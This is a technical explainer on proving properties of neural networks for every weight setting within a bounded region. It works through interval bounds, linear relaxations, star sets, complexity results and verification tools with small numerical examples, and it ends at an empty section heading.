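# Certifying neural network properties over neighborhoods of weights

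## What does it mean to prove a property for a whole region of weights?

A neural network is a function of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the network is in use. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about such functions, for instance that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Most of these proofs treat the weights as constants. Retraining changes the weights, so the old proof doesn't cover the new network.

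Certification over a neighborhood of weights avoids this problem by treating the weights as unknowns too. Each weight may vary within stated limits, and the proof covers all of the infinitely many networks within those limits. If the developer then retrains the network, or rounds its weights to save memory, the proof still holds as long as the new weights fall within the limits. How useful this is depends largely on how wide the limits are.

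### Networks, properties and verifiers

We write f(x, θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. The networks in this literature are mostly feedforward, meaning that values pass through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies its incoming values by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A classifier's last layer produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

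A property is a statement about the network's outputs that someone wants to prove. For a classifier, it is usually that the network labels a given input correctly. The usual measure is the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and a positive margin means the label is correct. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an unsafe set, which contains every list of scores in which some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one, so a tie counts as an error. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) allows any safe set that linear inequalities on the final outputs can describe, so it also covers tasks such as keeping a numerical prediction between two limits.

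Some properties concern the data as a whole. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) score the network on each example with a function φ, where lower is better, and require the average of φ over the data distribution to be at most a threshold δ. In their experiments φ is one minus the accuracy, so δ = 0.1 would require an accuracy of at least 90 percent. This is weaker than requiring a positive margin on every image, because individual answers may change from right to wrong as long as the average stays within the threshold.

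A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property. It is sound if it never certifies a region containing a network that violates the property. A sound verifier may still fail to certify a region where every network satisfies the property. A verifier is complete if it always determines whether the property holds throughout the region. Most methods for weight regions are incomplete because of how the arithmetic changes when the weights become unknowns.

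### Moving the quantifier to the weights

Let A be a set of inputs and S the set of acceptable outputs. The ordinary claim fixes the weights at some θ₀:

for every x in A, f(x, θ₀) lies in S.

The new claim has a second "for every", which ranges over a region T of weights:

for every θ in T and every x in A, f(x, θ) lies in S.

The set A may contain a single input. Weng, Zhao and colleagues study that case in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, where the image is fixed, the weights vary, and the margin on that image must stay positive. Wicker and colleagues also allow small changes to the input while the weights vary.

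Proving a property for a region of weights differs from proving it for a region of inputs because weights multiply the values that pass through a network. A network with an input x, one weight w₁ leading to a single neuron, a second weight w₂ leading out of it, and no activation function has the output w₂ × w₁ × x. If both weights are fixed at 1, the output is a linear function of x, and its extremes over an interval can be found by checking the two ends. If x is instead fixed at 1 and each weight varies between 0.9 and 1.1, the output ranges from 0.81 to 1.21 and is no longer linear in the unknowns, because they multiply each other. With ten such layers, the output is a product of ten unknown weights.

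*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that letting the weights vary makes the problem harder in the worst case. If the weights are fixed and the network has no non-linear activations, a linear program can efficiently decide whether any allowed input produces a bad output. Once the weights may vary, deciding whether some allowed combination of weights and input produces a bad output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Complexity theorists call this class ∃ℝ. Certifying safety for ReLU networks with varying weights is complete for the complementary class ∀ℝ, whereas the fixed-weight version is co-NP-complete, a level that most theorists believe to be lower. Wurm's result still holds when the half-widths of the box of allowed weights shrink polynomially as the network grows.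 It also holds for a single fixed input, so the difficulty comes from varying the weights alone.

The theorem does not cover every case, and Wurm lists the exceptions. Its construction relies on weights that the network uses in two places, as a convolutional layer does when it slides one small filter across an image. The complexity is still open for box regions in networks where every weight appears only once, and for a single uncertain weight. The theorem also describes worst cases, which trained networks may not resemble. It still matters in practice. Many exact verifiers encode a ReLU network as linear constraints plus some yes-or-no variables, and this encoding cannot express products of unknowns, so adding the weights as extra variables to an existing tool does not work in general.

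### Boxes, balls and layers

The region T can have many shapes. The most common is a box, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. If both limits are the same distance from the current weight, that distance is the half-width, written ε when it is the same for all weights. Weng and colleagues define their main region this way. Wurm gives each weight a separate half-width, and a half-width of zero fixes the weight at its current value. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow the two limits to be at different distances from the current weight, which is useful when a weight can safely increase but not decrease.

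A norm ball limits the combined movement of many weights. In the Euclidean version, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. If a neuron has 10,000 incoming weights, a Euclidean ball of radius ε allows one of them to move by ε if the others stay still, or all of them to move by ε/100. A box of half-width ε allows all 10,000 to move by ε together, which takes the weight vector a distance of 100ε from the center. A guarantee over the box is therefore much stronger than one over the ball with the same ε. The single-layer theorem of Weng and colleagues covers a family of norms that includes the box, applied separately to each neuron's incoming weights.

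Which layers may vary matters just as much. When the input is fixed and only one layer varies, everything before that layer is constant, so the layer's sums are linear in the unknown weights and the problem with products does not arise. Zubair and colleagues prove that the set of possible sums can then be described exactly. If a second layer also varies, its unknown weights multiply values that already depend on the first layer's unknown weights, and the paper's method computes only an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. A certificate for one layer is therefore easier to get, but it covers only updates that leave all the other layers unchanged.

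Researchers use different names for a region of weights over which a property has been proved. Wicker and colleagues call it a safe set of weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it a locally invariant domain, and require it to be connected and to contain the current weights. Here, "certified region" refers to both.

### Why an update inside the region is safe

The argument that makes certified regions useful for retraining takes two lines:

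1. The verifier has proved the property for every weight vector in T.
2. The updated weights lie in T, so the property holds for them.

Neither line involves the training data, the learning algorithm or the number of training steps, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the data or the weights left T during training, as long as the final weights are in T. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' definition of a safe update mechanism similarly requires it to respect the threshold δ for every possible new dataset. The original network must therefore have the property already, because the new dataset could be empty and the update could change nothing. The definition also cannot guarantee success on the new task, because some datasets are impossible to learn from.

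Ordinary training can move the weights outside T. Projection brings them back by replacing them with the nearest point in the region. This is easy for a box, because each weight that has passed a limit is set to that limit. If a weight must lie between 0.48 and 0.52 and training produces 0.57, projection changes it to 0.52, but it leaves 0.49 unchanged. The nearest point can be hard to find for more complicated shapes, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that an approximate projection is enough as long as the result lies in T. The developer can project after every training step or once at the end. Both give the same guarantee, though what the network learns may differ.

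The argument extends to several properties. If a network has learned three tasks and each has its own certified region, weights in all three regions keep all three guarantees. If the regions are boxes, their overlap is also a box. For each weight, its lower limit is the highest of the three lower limits, and its upper limit is the lowest of the three upper limits. Adding a task can shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged.

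The definitions so far allow a region that contains only the original weights, provided the original network has the property. Such a region is useless because projection would undo every update, so the region's size matters. If one region contains another, the best network in the larger region is at least as good at the new task as the best in the smaller, because the larger region includes every network in the smaller one. The comparison is less clear when neither region contains the other, since a box can be very large in directions that do not help with the new task. Finding a region that is both large and useful is itself an optimization problem.

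Regulators have an interest in approving updates in advance. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) that makers of AI-enabled devices describe their planned modifications, how they will validate them, and their likely impact. Once the agency has reviewed the plan, the maker need not file a new submission for each modification in it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues see a use for certified regions here, although the guidance refers to "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, a much weaker standard than mathematical proof.

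### Where the question came from

Early work on weight regions was motivated less by retraining than by problems such as hardware errors. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in the memory that stores the weights, and analog chips reproduce each weight only approximately. Weng and colleagues considered an attack that slightly alters the weights of a single layer so that the network misclassifies chosen images but behaves normally on the rest. They also applied the same mathematics to quantization, which routinely rounds weights to a coarse grid so that a network can run on cheaper hardware. Rounding to the nearest grid point moves a weight by at most half the grid spacing. If that is less than the certified half-width, the rounded network keeps its certified answers. Weng and colleagues used this condition to constrain the rounding.

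Weight regions also arise in work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single setting. Each draw from the distribution gives a different ordinary network. Wicker and colleagues wanted the probability that a random draw is safe for all inputs in a given set. They showed that it equals the probability that the distribution assigns to the set of all safe weights. That set is too complicated to compute, so they certify non-overlapping boxes inside it and add up the boxes' probabilities to get a guaranteed lower bound. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) extends this idea to networks that control a system indefinitely. There the region is a box around the mean of each weight, and the controller rejects any draw outside it. Rejection is cruder than projection but relies on the same two lines of argument.

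Retraining entered this research through continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and tends to lose its ability to do the earlier ones (catastrophic forgetting). *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) describes InterContiNet, a training method that gives every weight an interval, defined by a center and a radius, and keeps later training inside the intervals left by the previous task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then separated the region from the training method, so any algorithm can propose the update.

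These uses require different things of a certificate. When a chip's tolerances or an attacker's reach determine the region, certifying only half of it still leaves the engineer without a guarantee. A developer who retrains a network chooses the region and keeps the weights inside it. A small certified region tightly constrains learning, but the guarantee still holds within it.

### When the verifier cannot certify a region

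A failed attempt at certification does not show that the property is false, because even a sound verifier can fail to prove a property that holds. Suppose a network has one uncertain weight w, anywhere between 0 and 2, and on a certain input its only hidden neuron has the value w. The correct class scores w and the wrong class scores w − 0.5, so the margin is always 0.5 and every network in the region answers correctly. A verifier that bounds each score separately computes a range of 0 to 2 for the correct class and −0.5 to 1.5 for the wrong one. The worst combination of these is 0 against 1.5, a margin of −1.5. This combination cannot occur, because both scores depend on the same w, but the verifier does not track that dependence and so cannot certify the region.

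Zubair and colleagues therefore treat the result as inconclusive when their over-approximation touches the unsafe set. If the computed set of outputs were exact, contact would mean that some allowed weights break the property, but an over-approximation can include outputs that no allowed weights produce. For the same reason, the half-width that Weng and colleagues compute is a lower bound on what the network can withstand.

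Showing that a region is unsafe takes separate evidence, namely a weight vector inside it that gives a bad output for some input from the set. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defines both safe and unsafe sets of weights, and neither kind needs to be as large as it could be. Weights that fall in neither remain undecided. If an update moves the weights outside a certified region, they are undecided too. The new network may well have the property, but the developer has to check it again.

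## How are a network's outputs bounded when its weights can vary?

A verifier computes output bounds that hold for every network in the region, since it cannot run infinitely many networks one by one. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each weight with its allowed interval and computes lower and upper bounds for each neuron, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the property holds throughout the region. Other methods also track how each neuron's value depends on the weights, which takes more time and memory but often lets them certify larger regions.

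### Intervals through a network

Suppose a weight w lies between a and b, and the value h that it multiplies lies between l and u. The product wh reaches its extremes when both factors are at a limit, so the verifier only has to compare al, au, bl and bu. The neuron's lower limit is the sum of the smallest product from each incoming connection, and its upper limit is the sum of the largest.

There is a version of this rule for whole matrices. Let C hold the centers of a layer's weight intervals and R their radii, or half-widths. Let c and r hold the centers and radii of the incoming values. Every possible product then lies in

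C c ± (|C| r + R |c| + R r),

where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. The term |C| r carries forward the uncertainty from earlier layers, R |c| adds the uncertainty in this layer's own weights, and R r covers the case where both deviate together. The last two terms combine into R (|c| + r), so the rule takes three ordinary matrix products. A bias adds its center to the center and its radius to the radius.

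The verifier next bounds the output of the activation function. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the lower and upper limits of its input gives the limits of its output. The same is true of tanh and any other function that never decreases. The verifier then converts the new limits back into a center and a radius and moves on to the next layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who use this method, say it takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

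The rule can be applied to a small network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one output and no biases. The input is (1, 2), and the first layer's weight matrix is the identity, so the hidden neurons receive 1 and 2. The output weights are 2 and −0.5, so the output is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Each of the six weights, including the two zeros in the identity matrix, can vary by up to ε. The goal is to find the values of ε for which the output stays positive.

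1. The first hidden neuron receives (1 ± ε) × 1 + (0 ± ε) × 2, which is 1 ± 3ε. The second receives (0 ± ε) × 1 + (1 ± ε) × 2, which is 2 ± 3ε. Both stay positive if ε is below 1/3, so ReLU changes nothing.
2. The first product at the output is at least (2 − ε)(1 − 3ε) = 2 − 7ε + 3ε².
3. The second weight is negative, so its product is lowest when the hidden value is highest: (−0.5 − ε)(2 + 3ε) = −1 − 3.5ε − 3ε².
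4. The squared terms cancel in the sum, and the output is at least 1 − 10.5ε.

The interval rule therefore certifies a positive output for every ε below 2/21, or about 0.095. This bound is exact because, if the first layer's rows become (1 − ε, −ε) and (ε, 1 + ε) and both output weights drop by ε, the output is 1 − 10.5ε, which reaches zero at ε = 2/21.

The center-and-radius rule does slightly worse on the same network. It gives an interval with center 1 and radius 7.5ε + 3ε + 6ε², so the lower limit is 1 − 10.5ε − 6ε² and the rule certifies only up to ε of about 0.0905. The rule is less precise because it forces every interval to be symmetric around the product of the centers. The true range of (2 ± ε)(1 ± 3ε) runs from 2 − 7ε + 3ε² to 2 + 7ε + 3ε². An interval centered on 2 that includes the top end must also extend down to 2 − 7ε − 3ε², which the product never reaches.

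This loss is easy to avoid after a ReLU layer, because the incoming values cannot be negative. The verifier can compute the exact lower limit with two matrix products, by multiplying each weight's lowest allowed value by the incoming value's lower limit if that weight value is positive, or by the incoming value's upper limit if it is negative.

### Where intervals lose information

The interval rule was exact in that example because each weight and each hidden value is used only once in computing the output. In most networks, a hidden value feeds many neurons, and an interval doesn't record which values came from the same source.

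Suppose the first hidden neuron from the example, h = ReLU(z) with z in 1 ± 3ε, feeds two classes. The correct class scores 2h, the wrong class scores h, and only the first layer's weights vary. If the verifier bounds the scores separately, the correct class scores at least 2 − 6ε and the wrong class at most 1 + 3ε. The difference is then at least 1 − 9ε, so the verifier certifies ε below 1/9. As with the single uncertain weight in the previous section, these two extremes cannot occur together, because both scores depend on the same h. If the verifier instead bounds the difference directly, 2h − h = h is at least 1 − 3ε, so it certifies ε below 1/3. This is the true limit, because at ε = 1/3 some allowed weights make h zero and the classes tie.

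The better bound takes almost no extra computation. Before the last multiplication, the verifier subtracts the wrong class's output weights from the correct class's and uses the result as the weights of a single neuron. This also works when the output weights vary. If both output weights have half-width ε, bounding the two outputs separately gives a lower bound of 1 − 11ε on their difference, which certifies only ε below 1/11. Subtracting first gives a weight of 1 ± 2ε, so the difference is at least (1 − 2ε)(1 − 3ε), which is positive for ε below 1/3.

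Subtracting the output weights does not help if the dependence arises earlier. Suppose a second hidden layer copies h into two neurons, the correct class scores the first copy minus the second plus 1, and the wrong class always scores 0. The margin is then 1 whatever the first-layer weights are. Interval propagation gives each copy the range 1 ± 3ε and computes a margin of 1 ± 6ε, so it certifies only up to ε = 1/6. A method must track that both copies came from the same neuron to get this case right.

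Such losses build up in deep networks. If each neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, the rule multiplies an incoming radius by 10 at each layer, whatever the signs of the weights, and by 1,000 over three layers. Independent random deviations would partly cancel and stay about the same size from layer to layer. The true worst case after three layers can lie anywhere from about the original radius to 1,000 times that radius.

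Uncertainty in the earliest layers' weights widens the output bounds most, because it passes through every later layer. Even in the small network above, the first layer accounts for 7.5ε of the 10.5ε. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that interval bounds get looser as networks become deeper and wider, and that the early layers' weight intervals contribute disproportionately to the final bounds.

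### Linear bounds for one varying layer

Weng and colleagues keep the weights in the formula instead of replacing them with numbers at each layer. If only layer N varies, the values φ that enter it are constants, so only the ReLU functions after its sums can make the output non-linear.

The method first computes limits l and u for the input y of each ReLU. If both limits are positive, ReLU passes y through unchanged, and if both are negative, it outputs zero. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the method traps ReLU between two parallel lines:

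s · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ s · (y − l), with slope s = u / (u − l).

If y ranges from −1 to 3, for instance, the slope is 3/4. The upper line matches ReLU at both ends of the range, but at y = 0 it gives 0.75 where ReLU gives 0.

The method bounds a class score from below by working backward from the output. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient in the score is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. After the last substitution, the lower bound is linear in the weights of layer N. It has one coefficient for each neuron in that layer, and ω denotes the list of these coefficients. Swapping the lines in the same procedure gives an upper bound.

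It remains to find the lowest value of this linear function over the region. Let the change in each neuron's incoming weights have p-norm at most ε. Hölder's inequality limits the resulting change in that neuron's sum to ε‖φ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lowest value is therefore

(value at the original weights) − ε · ‖ω‖₁ · ‖φ‖_q.

For a box, p is infinite and q is 1, so ‖φ‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. For a Euclidean ball around each neuron's weights, ‖φ‖_q is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. If the input is (1, 2), ‖φ‖_q is 3 for the box and about 2.24 for the ball.

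The formula holds for a given ε, but the goal is to find the largest ε it certifies. Raising ε lowers the correct class's lower limit and raises the other classes' upper limits, so bisection can find it. The verifier tries a value, recomputes the limits and the slopes, and checks whether the correct class's lower limit exceeds every other class's upper limit. It tries a larger ε after a success and a smaller one after a failure. Each trial halves the remaining interval, so ten trials narrow it about a thousandfold.

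In the example with two copies of h, this method gives the exact answer for every ε below 1/3, because both copies are linear in the same weights and their coefficients cancel when the verifier subtracts one from the other. But Weng and colleagues bound each class score separately at the end. With scores of 2h and h, the formula gives a lower bound of 2 − ε × 2 × 3 for the correct class and an upper bound of 1 + ε × 1 × 3 for the wrong one, so the method certifies only up to ε = 1/9. Applying the same linear bounds to the difference between the scores would give 1/3.

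### A bound from the sizes of later layers

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, bound the difference between two class scores directly. Their argument follows the largest possible change through the network:

1. If every weight in layer N moves by at most ε, each neuron's sum in that layer changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values entering the layer.
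2. ReLU cannot enlarge a change.
3. A later neuron's sum changes by at most the largest change in the layer before it, times the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's incoming weights. The method uses the largest such sum in each layer.
4. At the output, the margin between two classes changes by at most the remaining change times the sum of the absolute differences between their output weights.

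Multiplying these factors gives the bound. For scores of 2h and h, the output weights differ by 1 and the input contributes a factor of 3, so the margin changes by at most 3ε. The method therefore certifies ε up to 1/3, which is better than Weng and colleagues' method does in this case. For the two copies of h, the method adds the absolute values of 1 and −1 and bounds the change by 6ε, so it certifies ε only up to 1/6.

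The bound can be much looser in deep networks, because it applies the largest sum in each layer to every neuron in that layer. It also counts the weights of neurons that stay switched off throughout the region. When a single layer varies, interval propagation with exact products and subtracted output weights is never looser, because it tracks each neuron's own change. The advantage of Tsai and colleagues' bound is its short formula. The verifier can find the certified ε without a search by dividing the original margin by the other factors, and the formula is simple enough to use as a penalty during training.

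If only the last layer varies, the bound is twice ε times the sum of the values entering that layer, because the two classes' weights can move in opposite directions. The bound is exact because no activation function follows the last layer. Weng and colleagues' method gives the same bound, and all the methods performed similarly on the last layer in Zubair and colleagues' experiments.

### Star sets

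ModelStar, the method of Zubair and colleagues, computes a set that contains every list of values a layer can produce. The set has the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is the center, the v's are directions, and the α's are coefficients subject to linear constraints. Such a star set can have slanted sides. With center (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients that are non-negative and add up to at most 1, it is a triangle. Intervals can only describe the square around it.

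Each weight perturbation shifts the layer's sums along one direction. In the small network, raising the top-left weight by α₁ adds α₁ × (1, 0) to the first layer's sums, because the first input is 1. Raising the top-right weight by α₂ adds α₂ × (2, 0), because the second input is 2. The bottom-row weights give the directions (0, 1) and (0, 2) in the same way. The layer's possible sums are therefore (1, 2) plus any combination of these four directions with coefficients between −ε and ε. Perturbations can also have different limits, and one perturbation can move several weights together, for instance one weight by α and another by α/2.

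This description of the first varying layer's sums is exact, but it needs a direction for every weight. The first layer of the digit classifier that Zubair and colleagues tested has 802,816 weights and 1,024 neurons. They therefore merge directions. In the example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) both affect only the first neuron, so a single direction (1, 0) with a coefficient between −3ε and 3ε can replace them. In a fully connected layer where the weights vary independently, each weight feeds only one neuron, so merging keeps the description exact and leaves at most one direction per neuron.

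In a convolutional layer, merging does lose information, because the layer uses the same weight at many positions. Suppose a filter has a single weight, which multiplies the value 1 at one position and the value 2 at another. Changing the weight by α changes the outputs by α and 2α, so the possible outputs form a line segment. Merging treats the two changes as independent and replaces the segment with a rectangle. The second output minus twice the first is always zero on the segment but ranges from −4ε to 4ε on the rectangle.

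Zubair and colleagues kept separate directions for the first two convolutional layers of a digit classifier, which have 72 and 1,152 weights. They merged the directions for the next three layers, the largest of which has 73,728 weights. They give this merging as the main reason the later layers' certified perturbations were much smaller.

After the varying layer, the star set passes through the rest of the network. Fixed linear layers transform the center and each direction without loss. ReLU needs an approximation when its input y can have either sign. The star method then adds a new coefficient for the neuron's output and requires it to be at least zero, at least y, and at most the upper line described above. Weng and colleagues' method must use a single lower line. For y between −1 and 3, that line allows an output as low as −0.75, which ReLU never produces and the star set excludes.

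At the end, the verifier checks whether the star set touches the unsafe set. For each wrong class, it solves a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently. The scores share coefficients, so the verifier does not combine a high h for one class with a low h for another. It therefore certifies the example with scores 2h and h up to the true limit of 1/3.

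The method can be slow because finding the limits of the neurons before each ReLU layer can require many more linear programs, each of which grows with the number of directions. Zubair and colleagues also tested VGG19, a large image classifier whose first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights. At the largest perturbation they tried on that layer, verification took an average of 120 minutes per image.

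### When several layers vary

All three methods become less precise when a second layer varies, because of the products of unknown weights. In the small network, write the hidden values as 1 + a₁ and 2 + a₂, and the output weights as 2 + b₁ and −0.5 + b₂. The a's lie between −3ε and 3ε, and the b's between −ε and ε. Multiplying out gives

output = 1 + 2a₁ − 0.5a₂ + b₁ + 2b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂.

The first five terms fit into a star set, but the last two do not because they are products of unknowns. ModelStar replaces each product with a new unknown that can take any value between the product's limits, here −3ε² and 3ε². The linear terms can lower the output by 10.5ε and the two new unknowns by another 6ε², so the lower limit is 1 − 10.5ε − 6ε², which the center-and-radius rule also gives.

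The extra loss comes from a combination of values that no weights produce. The linear terms are lowest when a₁ = −3ε and b₁ = −ε, which makes a₁b₁ equal to +3ε². The star set allows −3ε² there because it no longer links the product to its factors. Plain interval arithmetic with exact products gives 1 − 10.5ε on this network, so star sets do not always give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic.

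The difference hardly matters in a network this small. But if a neuron in the second varying layer receives 1,000 values, each with a radius of 100ε, the products can contribute up to 1,000 × 100ε × ε, or 100,000ε². That is 0.1 for ε = 0.001 and 10 for ε = 0.01. A third varying layer multiplies these terms by another set of unknowns.

If the incoming star set has m directions and the layer has q perturbations, there are also m × q products, which is far too many to store. ModelStar merges the products into at most one direction per neuron, so a layer of n neurons has at most m + q + n directions. The linear terms stay linked to the original perturbations, but the merged products do not.

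Weng and colleagues' method is fast but discards more information about how the outputs depend on the weights. It uses their linear bounds up to the layer before the second varying one, then converts the results to intervals, which no longer track any dependence on the weights. It applies the center-and-radius rule to the second varying layer and ordinary interval propagation to the rest. Zubair and colleagues wrote their own implementation for comparison because they could not find the code in the published repository. With the third and fourth layers of a digit classifier varying, ModelStar certified all 200 test images at some perturbation sizes where this method certified none.

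The printed formula for the lower limit in Weng and colleagues' rule has a sign error. It adds ε times the sum of the centers of the incoming values instead of subtracting it. For the small network, the printed formula would give 1 − 4.5ε − 6ε², which is 0.49 at ε = 0.1. The true minimum is −0.05, so a verifier that implements the formula as printed would certify a region that contains violations.

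Tsai and colleagues also have theorems for several varying layers, but Zubair and colleagues left them out of the comparison because they said no such bound existed. One can think of the argument as changing the layers one at a time, starting with the first. The change in each layer's weights multiplies the values coming from the layers already changed, and the result passes through later layers that still have their original weights. The total error is the sum of these contributions. If the verifier has an upper limit on the values that enter each layer, no products of unknowns remain.

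The printed theorems compute that limit by raising every weight in the earlier varying layers by ε, except in the first layer, where each weight moves by ε in the direction of its input's sign. This does not always give the largest values, because a higher value multiplied by a negative weight lowers the next layer's sum. For example, suppose a network has an input of 1, first-layer weights of 1 and 2, a single second-layer neuron with weights −1 and 1, and two classes with output weights 1 and 0. The class scores then differ by 1. For ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a difference of at most 1.784, but first-layer weights of 0.9 and 2.1, second-layer weights of −0.9 and 1.1, and output weights of 1.1 and −0.1 produce a difference of 1.8. Using upper limits from interval propagation would repair the argument. The bound for a single layer does not have this problem.

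Linear bounds can handle products too. If w is at least l_w and h is at least l_h, then (w − l_w)(h − l_h) cannot be negative, and therefore

wh ≥ l_h · w + l_w · h − l_w · l_h.

The right-hand side is linear in w and h, so a verifier can keep working backward through the network without losing the dependence on either. The bound equals the true product whenever w or h is at its lower limit. When both are at their upper limits, it falls short by the area of the rectangle of allowed values of w and h. In the small network, the lowest output happens to occur where these bounds are exact, so they give 1 − 10.5ε.

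### What general verification tools support

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) built linear bounds for products into a general library called auto_LiRPA. The library represents a network as a graph of operations that starts from both weights and inputs, either of which can vary. The same algorithm works backward from the output in each case to compute linear bounds on it in terms of whatever varies. The output can be a class score, a margin or the training loss, so the verifier does not have to bound the scores separately.

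As a demonstration, Xu and colleagues bounded the loss of a three-layer network, with 64, 64 and 10 neurons, over a Euclidean ball of weights. They then trained networks on small parts of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST image datasets to keep this bound low, to study whether networks generalize better when small weight changes barely affect the loss. They did not measure how large an update the ball could accommodate.

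The auto_LiRPA library still supports varying weights, and its *Examples* page includes a script for certifying and training networks under weight perturbations. By default, the script uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output, a combination known as CROWN-IBP. Users can also choose linear bounds throughout, which requires a separate backward pass for each inner layer whose bounds the verifier needs.

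NNV, a general verifier that runs in MATLAB, now includes ModelStar. According to NNV's *Weight Perturbation (ModelStar)* tutorial, the user selects a layer and sets the perturbation as a fraction of that layer's weight range, the largest weight minus the smallest. Rounding weights to 8 bits, for example, moves each by at most about 0.2 percent of that range. The tool can also perturb only selected weights or several layers at once. It certifies fewer images when several layers are perturbed, according to the tutorial, which recommends starting with the output layer and working backward.

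The best-known tool built on auto_LiRPA is α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition VNN-COMP in 2021 and, according to auto_LiRPA's project page, uses the library to compute its bounds. When those bounds are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases, for instance one where a ReLU is on and one where it is off. Although auto_LiRPA supports varying weights, splitting on ReLUs is not a complete search when several layers vary, because the output still contains products of unknown weights after every ReLU is fixed. The search would also have to split the weight intervals.

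If only one fully connected layer varies, a verifier needs no special support for varying weights. For a fixed image, if each weight in that layer can change by up to ε, each of the layer's sums can take any value within ε‖φ‖₁ of its original value, independently of the others, where φ is the layer's input vector. The developer can therefore treat these sums as the input to the rest of the network and use an ordinary verifier to check that it classifies every combination of sums in these ranges correctly. The answer is exact if the verifier is complete. This method does not work if a second layer also varies, because the rest of the network then contains unknown weights too.

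## How does the proof cover more than one input?

The methods described so far bound a network's outputs for one fixed input. A developer who updates a classifier needs to know how it will perform on many inputs, including ones that nobody has collected yet. Proofs over a region T of weights make four kinds of claim:

1. For one input, every network in T gives an acceptable output.
2. For a finite test set, every network in T is right on all the inputs, or on at least a stated share of them.
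3. For a continuous set of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given one, every network in T gives an acceptable output on all of them.
4. For a distribution of inputs, every network in T has an average score that meets a threshold.

### One input at a time

Weng and colleagues, Tsai and colleagues, and Zubair and colleagues can repeat their calculations for many images and count the successes, but each proof covers a single image.

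This matters most when the property covers a range of inputs. Zubair and colleagues tested a network from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The inputs include the speeds and headings of two aircraft and the distance between them, and each safety property gives a range for every input. Zubair and colleagues let the weights vary but fixed each input at the midpoint of its range. A successful proof therefore shows that every network in the region gives acceptable advice in one encounter, but it does not cover the other encounters in the range.

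Zubair and colleagues used midpoints again for a network that predicts how long aircraft components will last. Three of its properties require the prediction to move in the right direction when a condition indicator rises, and three require small input changes to have small effects. Testing a single input cannot establish either kind of property. A star set could represent many inputs at once, but multiplying the unknown inputs by the unknown weights would loosen the bounds, and they leave that analysis to future work.

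### Adding up the worst cases

If a property must hold on every input in a finite set, the verifier can certify each input separately over the same region. This loses no precision, because the combined claim is true exactly when all the separate claims are.

Average accuracy is harder to certify. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bounds to find the worst score for each example anywhere in the region, then average these scores. If the verifier certifies 9,300 of 10,000 images, every network in the region is right on at least 93 percent of them. The bound is sound but can be pessimistic, because the worst weights may differ from image to image, and a network has only one set of weights.

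Suppose a network has one weight w between −1 and 1, computes the score wx + 0.5, and is correct when the score is positive. The test set contains the inputs 1 and −1.

- For x = 1, the score is w + 0.5, so the network is wrong if w is −0.5 or lower.
- For x = −1, the score is 0.5 − w, so the network is wrong if w is 0.5 or higher.

No single w misclassifies both inputs, so the true worst accuracy is 50 percent. But the lowest score for each input is −0.5, so the verifier certifies neither and the certified accuracy is 0 percent. Both lowest scores are exact, so a more precise method for single inputs would not raise the certified accuracy.

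The gap can be much larger. One example has ten inputs spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, two weights confined to a disc of radius 1, and the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + 0.96. For each input, some pair of weights in the disc fails, but no pair fails on more than one input, so the true worst accuracy is 90 percent while the certified accuracy is still 0.

Something similar happens in ordinary classifiers. Raising the bias of one class's score makes images of the other classes harder to classify correctly and images of that class easier, and lowering it does the reverse. The sum of worst cases counts the harm from both changes, although no single network can have the same bias both raised and lowered.

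Splitting the region can recover some of the loss. In the one-weight example, the network is always right on −1 if w is between −1 and 0, and always right on 1 if w is between 0 and 1. Certifying the two halves separately therefore gives the true answer of 50 percent. But halving the interval of each of p weights produces 2^p boxes, so splitting is practical for only a few weights.

The sum of worst cases also proves more than an accuracy threshold requires. It identifies 9,300 particular images that the network classifies correctly after any update inside the region. A developer who only cares about accuracy doesn't need this extra guarantee, and it makes the region smaller.

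### Letting inputs and weights vary together

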